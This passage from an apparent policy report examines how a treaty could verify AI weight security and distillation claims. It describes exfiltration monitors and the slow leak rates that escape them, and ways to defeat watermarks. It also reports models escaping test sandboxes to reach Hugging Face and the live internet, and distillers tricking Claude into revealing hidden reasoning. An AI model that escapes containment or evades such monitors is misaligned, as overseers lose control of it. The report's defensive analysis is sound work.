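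Washington has even less power over Chinese releases. Bessent has warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation. Even a blacklisting would not remove files that people had already downloaded.

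### Whether Beijing could

China's government has a firmer legal basis for stopping a release, and it has begun setting up controls it could use to do so. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry on 16 October, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must name the recipient, the country and the technology, and state its intended use.

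The ministry's explanation is closer to Bessent's promise than anything in the two governments' joint statements. A spokesperson said, according to Xinhua, that tools for generating malicious code could endanger national security and the common security of humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. The proposal would ban exports of that technology and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searching for software flaws.

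The same proposal would automatically license companies that open-source AI technology, in most cases as soon as they reported the release, and would exempt technology already in the public domain from the controls. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. The account also said that companies could keep commercialising their models as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

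The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had found the same two aims in a July speech by Xi, who called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. Much may depend on whether officials would treat a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills as the banned technology.

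If Beijing registered every open release and shared the register, outside inspectors could compare it with what appears on the repositories. An unregistered upload would suggest a leak or a company that had evaded the rules, while a registered one would show that the government had knowingly allowed the release, which would settle most arguments about responsibility. The United States has no equivalent register.

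### The case for open release

Researchers outside the big companies need weights to study how models work, and the provenance and refusal experiments described above would have been impossible without them. Open models also let a hospital or a government run AI on its own machines, without sending its data to a foreign company or worrying that the company will cut it off, which is a realistic worry after the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models themselves, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones. A promise meant to prevent misuse also concentrates a great deal of power if it allows only a few companies and two governments to hold the best models.

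In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others warned in an open letter that early restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026). This is a good argument against the United States alone ending the publication of weights, but a much weaker one against the United States and China ending it together. Even Anthropic, which doesn't publish its own frontier models, opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

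The usual reply is that a rule could exempt nearly all open models by applying only above a high threshold. If that threshold were the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, students, hospitals and most start-ups could do their work with models well below it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a related position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

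That reply is strong when the rule takes effect but weakens as the technology advances. After a few years, a threshold set at today's frontier might cover most new open models. The rule would then cause many of the problems its critics fear, unless governments had raised the threshold as defences improved.

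## Checking that weights have not been stolen or leaked

The theft clause of the draft treaty forbids any copy of a covered model's weights outside the declared sites, but weights can be copied quickly. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer the one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model in about 13 minutes. Nobody can search every portable drive in a country, so inspectors have to check how well the owner guards the copies it has declared.

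The large size of weight files makes them somewhat easier to guard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights partly because of their size. An engineer can memorise a model's design, but a terabyte of weights has to leave the building on a device or through a cable. Training methods are as hard to contain as designs, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. However, a thief who takes only the methods still has to train a model, while one who takes the weights only has to run it.

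### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies, and drew up five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level describes the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
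| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their few top-priority operations |

Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds more. At SL2 a company gathers all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. At SL3 it assumes the attacker may work there, so it requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. At SL4 it builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At SL5 it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, in case an attacker knows of a flaw the company doesn't: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

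SL3 may be too weak a standard for Bessent's promise, even though the promise is about non-state actors. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model from an SL3 site and then lose it or pass it on. Criminals are also getting better tools. RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Washington think tank IFP, that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Measures that would have stopped a gang in 2024 may not stop one that has a model with Mythos's hacking skills.

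The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In an essay, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5. The first revision of a detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in May 2026.

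No leading developer in either country seems to have published an independent assessment of its security level. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart added that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though developers would probably confine them to data centres over time.

The best public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated level 3 of its own security scale, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers and includes limits on outgoing data. This level is similar in purpose to RAND's SL3. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices under the EU's AI Act. Neither self-report would satisfy a suspicious government. Chinese developers provide even less public evidence. Theft matters less for most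 of their current models because they publish the weights, but it would matter once a protocol stopped them from publishing.

### What an inspector could examine

An inspector at a declared site would need a complete list of the copies of the weights there, which would be long. Every group of chips that runs the model for customers holds a complete copy in memory. If eight chips share a copy, a fleet of 100,000 chips holds 12,500 copies. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, in case a machine fails, and the last few saves are nearly as capable as the finished model. Backups and copies on partners' servers belong on the list too.

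The inspector would then ask who can access the weights. Suppose each authorised person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying the file in a given year. With 20 people, the chance that at least one does is 2%, but with 1,000 people it is 63%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Requiring two authorised people to open the weights together makes it safer to authorise more people, because a thief would need an accomplice. The inspector can test this rule by asking an authorised employee to try to open the weights alone.

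If the owner encrypts the weights, a thief needs both the encrypted file and the key. The owner can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it. RAND recommends developing similar devices specialised for AI. The weights also need protection while the model is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, which uses the sealed chip modes described earlier, but in mid-2024 RAND did not think it was ready for production. An inspector can count the security modules and look for the spare recovery keys that SL5 forbids. But a key is far smaller than a model, so a hidden spare key would be at least as hard to find as a hidden copy of the weights.

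Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If the storage system can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte takes 100 days. RAND includes a hardware-enforced limit in Security Level 4 (SL4), so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. Inspectors can test the limit in minutes by trying to send more data than it allows.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical may depend on which machines it covers. A storage server rarely has to send out a terabyte, but the servers that handle customers' requests send out huge amounts of text, and a limit on them can't be lower than what customers need.

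Logs show who opened the weights, when, and from which machine. RAND recommends hardware protection for these logs at SL4, so that an intruder can't erase the traces. Inspectors could pick log entries at random and ask to see the approval for each one.

Inspectors can also stage a theft by trying to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights. RAND's SL4 includes automated and manual attempts to take the weights. If the site catches all of a team's 20 independent attempts, the inspectors can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 14% of such attempts. After 60 attempts without a miss, the figure falls below 5%. These percentages apply only to attackers about as skilled as the team. An intelligence service with a stock of unknown software flaws might still go undetected.

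Inspectors could check compliance with a clause that required these controls, at least at sites that let them in. The draft clause goes further and forbids the copy itself.

### How replaying answers limits a leak

An intruder who controlled the servers that answer customers could try to send out the weights hidden in ordinary replies. Inference verification uses the replay method described earlier to limit how much could leave this way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the owner logs every exchange along with its seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. An isolated machine replays a random sample, and the security team investigates any large differences from the logged replies. The researchers see this as a step from SL3 towards SL4.

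The method works because a model's text is almost entirely reproducible. At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the seed determines which token it picks. A re-run with the same seed should pick the same one. Because of rounding differences, though, the checker has to accept more than one token at some positions. If it would accept *A* tokens at a given position, an intruder can convey at most log₂ *A* bits there without failing the check. The limit for a whole answer is the sum over its positions:

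maximum leak = log₂ *A*₁ + log₂ *A*₂ + log₂ *A*₃ + …

A position with only one acceptable token cannot leak any information, since log₂ 1 is zero. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those positions had two, a 500-token answer could leak at most 10 bits. With no check and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the same answer could leak about 8,600 bits.

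Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the checker already has the full answer and can process all its tokens at once. The checker also needs only a small sample of messages. A terabyte of text is 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 that did.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the information that could otherwise have leaked could still get out. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

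The paper is inconsistent about two of its numbers. It gives the traffic in that example as "1000Gb" a day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, which would make this an eighth of a terabyte, but the researchers assume a terabyte a day elsewhere, so they almost certainly meant gigabytes. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² *percent* (0.01%). The test judges single tokens, so an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false positives at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate.

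Whether 200 days is long enough depends on how quickly the model loses its value. The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones, so after 200 days the stolen model might be no better than one anybody could download. But if the publication clause were working, no such model would be available to download, and the stolen one would stay valuable for longer.

The delay is also shorter for smaller files. At the same rate of leakage, a model compressed to 500 gigabytes would take 100 days to steal, and a 100-gigabyte model would take 20 days. Applying the 0.5% figure to a trillion-weight model is an extrapolation too, since the largest model tested was about a thirtieth of that size. The researchers leave open how far a determined attacker could raise the limit.

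### Detecting a slow leak

An owner can know how much a hidden thief could take without knowing whether there is one. A single mismatch between an answer and its re-run is weak evidence of theft, because honest servers produce mismatches too. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed honest answers from four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of the answers, depending on the model.

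Their solution is to let evidence build up over many answers. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how much each answer changes the score. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers. If *q* is 10%, for example, the highest λ allowed is 5, at which a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it.

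In honest traffic, the factor averages 1 or less, so the score doesn't tend to grow. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the score reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers average seven such scores, sound the alarm at 200, and allow another 1 in 200 for the chance that their estimates of *q* are too low. This limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%. A guarantee without a time limit would suit a treaty, since inspectors might watch the same site for years.

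The researchers ran 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. Less capable attackers set off the alarm every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. Better-informed attackers who leaked slowly sometimes went undetected. On one model, the monitor detected every leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but on another model of similar size it detected none at 0.030 bits. There were no false alarms.

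The leaks it missed were tiny. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 answers carry fewer than 300 bytes. Even if a terabyte of text, about 250 billion tokens, leaked data at that rate every day, a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years to leak. Watching for longer wouldn't necessarily catch such a leak, because the score doesn't tend to grow if the attack produces suspicious answers no more often than *q* allows. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that slow leaks could still carry small secrets.

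They also tried Rinberg and colleagues' token test as a simple alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off on nearly all the honest streams and never caught the less capable attackers. This is a weakness of the simple alarm and doesn't undermine the limit on leakage from Rinberg's team, who had deliberately left open how to combine results over time.

### How known incidents came to light

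There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. That could mean security is good or that any thefts went unnoticed. In the public incidents, people used a restricted model without permission, or models got out of the systems meant to contain them.

In April 2026, a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview without authorization on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story broke. A member showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported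 Access to Restricted AI Model*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The group had access to the hosted model and not its weights, but the model was one of the most closely restricted in the world, and the evidence that made the access public came from one of the intruders.

In July, OpenAI models being tested on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the test environment gave them no direct internet access, but that they found and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models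 were escaping their test environments. Logs are of little use if nobody acts on them, so an inspector should also ask how the site responded to its last few alarms.

OpenAI then tightened its procedures. Fortune (2026) reported in August that new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or test.

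On 20 September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run in which it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case (its argument that the run was safe) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

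This time the monitoring worked. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models. In October it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

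These two cases were escapes by running models, not thefts of weights, but controls on outgoing traffic are meant to prevent both. Even in a response as fast as 18 minutes, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry more than a terabyte, and it could carry 4.5 terabytes in the hour that OpenAI's August rule allows. To lose less than 1% of a one-terabyte model in that hour, a site would have to limit outgoing data to about 22 megabits per second. An inspector should therefore assess the alarm and the data limit together.

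Anthropic found similar escapes when it reviewed its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It disclosed three runs in which its models had reached real outside systems because network isolation at an outside testing partner was misconfigured. 北京商报 reports that two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. An inspector who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

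### When the state is the suspect

Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to want these breaches found. The replay methods rely on an owner who, like them, is trying to catch an intruder on its own servers. A government that suspects another of letting a favoured company have a covered model can't assume that the owner is honest.

| What replay needs | An owner guarding its own servers | A state under suspicion |
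|---|---|---|
| An honest checking machine | The owner builds and isolates one | Inspectors need replay hardware that both sides trust |
| Complete logs that nobody can alter | The owner's security team protects them | The state could leave traffic out |
| An unpredictable sample | The owner keeps the choice secret | Inspectors must choose after the state has committed to its logs |
| Honest traffic for estimating *q* | The owner records it before any attack | Inspectors have only the state's word that it is honest |
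| No physical theft | The owner has guards and locks | The guards work for the suspect |

Some of these problems have possible solutions. The mutually verified data centre described earlier could do the replaying, and taps on the network cables could show whether the logs are complete. But a state that wanted a private group to have a model could have an official carry it out on a drive, rather than spend 200 days sending it out through chat replies. Inference verification can therefore provide evidence that a state has guarded its models carefully, but very little evidence that it hasn't deliberately shared them.

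Inspectors would also learn nothing about copies made before their first visit or kept at undeclared sites. The frontier models of 2026 may already have copies that no future inspection could find. Models trained after a protocol took effect would be easier to track, because inspectors could be present from the start of training, watch the owner generate the encryption keys inside sealed hardware, and log each saved copy. That would give them a continuous record of custody, but only for declared training runs.

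On this report's scale, a leak through a declared site's replies is *limited*, provided inspectors have trusted replay hardware and complete logs. The rest of the theft clause has to be *trusted*, unless a whistleblower or another outside source reveals a copy.

States have their own reasons to keep their best models from rivals, so carelessness is probably a more common danger than deliberate transfer. Inspecting a site's controls addresses carelessness, but it would do much less about hackers who work for an intelligence service and also for themselves. A government could give such a group a model for official work, which might not count as a transfer to a non-state actor under the definition in Resolution 1540. The access logs would show an approved copy going to an approved user, and the breach would begin only when the group used the model for its own crimes.

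## Checking who uses hosted models and whether their answers train copies

A company that guards its weights perfectly still has to send its model's answers to customers. One clause of the draft treaty forbids unauthorised actors to train models on those answers, and another requires providers to identify their customers and serve only authorised ones. Checks on both begin with the provider's records of accounts, payments and requests, which outsiders normally can't see.

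### How distillation works

A distiller writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), records the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains a weaker model (the student) to predict each recorded answer token by token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Finally, the distiller tests the student on new problems and collects more answers in its weak areas. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

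A small number of one model's answers can be enough to improve another. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. After training, it solved 15 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, up from 8. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a similar project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a larger Qwen model.

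These students had already learned a lot of mathematics from ordinary text, so the examples probably did more to teach them how to use it than to add new facts. An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters but gained little factual knowledge. Distillation can also fail outright. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five of the 24 small students did no better after distillation than before.

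A copy trained on a model's answers is unlikely to learn to refuse as the original does, because someone collecting solutions to programming problems collects few refusals. If the original's filters block questions about biological weapons, whoever is training the copy can't collect those answers directly. Hacking ability is easier to copy, since much of it builds on ordinary programming.

### The campaigns against American models

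On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of harvesting their technology that month, according to Lawfare.

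Anthropic's later figures are much larger. The table uses those reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 302 billion |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion |
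| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 0.8 billion |

Even the largest of these campaigns is small compared with ordinary traffic. OpenAI said in October 2025 that developers were sending six billion tokens a minute through its API. At that rate, the campaign's 302 billion tokens would be about 50 minutes of traffic, or 0.04% of three months' traffic. If the average exchange were ten times longer, the share would still be under 0.4%. The 16 million exchanges reported in February come to 32 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

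None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry responded in September to similar accusations from American security agencies. It called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

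The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

These cases may not breach a promise like Bessent's. Alibaba is a non-state actor, but Beijing would presumably put it on its list of authorised developers. A protocol would have to specify whether a company needs permission from its own government or from the government of the country where the teacher model was built.

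### Linked accounts and repeated questions

A provider can link accounts that share payment methods, internet addresses or timing. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and that it traced them to specific researchers through details attached to the requests. The Moonshot campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise, but the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

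The prompts are also evidence. In one typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, which any customer might do. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

Spreading the work over many accounts hides both kinds of pattern. Lawfare reports that in one campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, more than 25,000 accounts generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day on average, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

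Account records can be strong evidence of who asked the questions, but they don't show what happened to the answers. To find that out, the provider needs the timing of a product launch, a leak from inside the suspected company, or a test of the model it may have trained on them. Anthropic has said it has high confidence in the February attributions but hasn't published an error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one without the underlying records.

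### Watermarks and planted answers

A text watermark is a slight, secret bias in a model's choice of words. In a simple version, a key divides the possible tokens at each position into two halves, and the model favours one half. The text looks ordinary to a reader without the key, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about half of unmarked text and more of watermarked text.

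A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked answers can inherit the watermark's bias. *TextSeal* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher generated 5,000 reasoning traces with each of three watermarks. All three watermarks were detectable in the students trained on those traces.

Suppose the student picks favoured tokens 51% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, that is on average 10 more than the 500 expected by chance, which is less than the normal random variation of about 16. In 100,000 tokens, the excess is 1,000 and the random variation is only about 158. If the tokens are independent, an excess that large would occur by chance less than one time in a billion. The test works well when the examiner can run the student as much as necessary.

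A distiller can try to defeat the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training, and Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can weaken or remove a watermark. A provider might give each account its own watermark key to trace which accounts supplied the training data, but *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the upper limit on false alarms rises with the number of keys tested. If 24,000 independent keys each have a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one will match an innocent model is 91%.

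A provider can also give suspected distillers distinctive answers to obscure questions, then later ask the student model the same questions. If it plants 20 such answers, each of which an unrelated model would give with a probability of 1%, the chance of three or more accidental matches is about 0.1%. The provider could publish a hash of the planted answers in advance, so that a third party could later confirm that it had not picked them to fit the student's answers.

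Planting answers misleads customers, some of whom will be innocent. In their September advisory on Chinese distillation, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend the related tactic of subtly altering responses so that suspected distillers gain less from them. In a June statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic had already apologised for using invisible protections in Fable 5 and said users should be able to see what protections were in place.

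### Statistical fingerprints

Without a watermark, an examiner can test whether the student finds the teacher's writing unusually predictable. A raw comparison works badly, because some models write text that any other model would find easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore compare the student with a reference, usually an earlier version of the same model:

score = reference's loss on the teacher's answer − student's loss on the same answer

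A high score means the student has become better at predicting that teacher. The researchers score several candidate teachers and look for the highest result. When the candidates included the true teacher, the method identified it for all 19 students that had improved in the experiments, and for all seven publicly released models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable trace.

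Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder, because the examiner has to choose how large a lead counts as proof. In the table, a false accusation means the test named another model as the teacher after the researchers removed the true teacher from the list.

| Test | Teacher detected | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| New student, unfamiliar teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
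| Public models taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Even if a test makes no false accusations in 19 trials, its true false-accusation rate could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. A real dispute is more likely to involve an unfamiliar teacher, since the examiner would have had little chance to calibrate the test on a new frontier model. If a government initially put the probability of copying at 20% and the test had the error rates in the second row, a positive result would raise that probability to only about 39%.

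The test also relied on the teacher's written reasoning. Using only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, so it might be able to run this test on a suspected student, while an outside examiner could not.

Chen and Du (2026) report better error rates in a smaller study, *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They trained sets of distilled and independent models, then compared a suspect model with both. Their test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, but it covered only one teacher, with about 7 billion weights, and one type of student.

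A model's answer about who made it is much weaker evidence. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) points out that a developer can easily train a student to give a different answer. It proposes looking instead at how mixture-of-experts models route each token to a few of their many internal sub-networks, because students tend to inherit the teacher's routing patterns.

### How an innocent model can look guilty

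The web now contains a lot of text written by AI models, including chatbot answers posted on forums, published articles, and datasets of model answers shared for others to train on. A developer that collects web pages in the ordinary way will therefore train on some of Claude's and ChatGPT's writing without opening an account. Its model may pick up their phrases, or even identify itself as ChatGPT.

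An experiment with unusual characters shows how this could mislead an examiner. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use rare typographical symbols more often than other models, and Rawat and colleagues built a test for that pattern. The test gave a statistically significant result for all four student models they had trained on o1's answers, but also for three of Google's Gemma 3 models, which they had chosen as controls because they did not expect them to be distilled from o1. An examiner who looked only for statistical significance would have accused Google of distilling o1, although a cautious one could still have told the groups apart because the controls had smaller scores.

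Watermarks have the same weakness, because watermarked text can also end up on the web. A positive test shows that the teacher's text reached the student, perhaps through several other models, but not that the student's developer collected it secretly. Answers planted only in replies to suspicious accounts are better evidence, provided nobody has posted them online.

The draft clause also needs narrower wording. It forbids training on a covered model's answers, which almost any developer using recent web text might do by accident. A workable version would forbid systematically collecting more than a stated amount of answers from a provider without permission.

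### Bessent's watermark claim

In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Bessent claimed that American models' "watermarks" had turned up in Chinese systems. He made the claim after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. On 21 July he said that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions if it found any, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

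The next day, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI experts objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, who works for Moonshot, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 was released to the public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

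Xian's reply is weaker than it sounds, because Fable 5 was also briefly available in June and a developer can distil during the last stage of training, which may take only days. The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them to improve a nearly finished model.

The September advisory repeats the accusation and gives more detail about the alleged campaigns. Its summary describes proxy services, shared subscriptions and billions of extracted tokens, but doesn't mention watermarks. Some of the advisory's dates look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Mistakes like these make the accusation harder to accept on the agencies' word, though they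 don't show that it is false.

Neither Bessent nor the agencies seem to have published a watermark test, a key or a set of matching answers, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant a real watermark or used the word loosely for similarities in style. Those would be very different kinds of evidence.

A third party could check a real watermark claim fairly easily, because K3's weights are public. The American company would give its secret key to a laboratory that both governments accepted. The laboratory would run the same test on K3 and on models finished before the teacher existed. A strong result for K3 alone would show that watermarked text had reached its training data. The company would then have to replace the key. Investigators would still need account records to show how the text got there.

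### What providers have changed since

In February Anthropic said it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most, and had begun sharing signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud companies. Anthropic also says it changed how its API handles edited conversations, because distillers had found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation.

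In October Anthropic reported that its new measures had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, and that its filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. Even an error rate that low can block more honest requests than distillation requests. If distillation made up 0.04% of requests, and a filter stopped all of it along with 0.1% of honest requests, about 70% of the blocked requests would be honest. An inspector therefore couldn't count every blocked request as a breach.

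Some outside evidence suggests that the measures work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because American defences against distillation had improved. This is one anonymous account, and new American limits on computing power threatened to delay the model further. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that month, so the measures had not stopped its progress.

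### Knowing the customer

A provider might want to keep out other customers besides distillers, such as criminals who use a model to plan attacks. They may need only a few conversations, so checking identity at sign-up matters more than looking for patterns in traffic.

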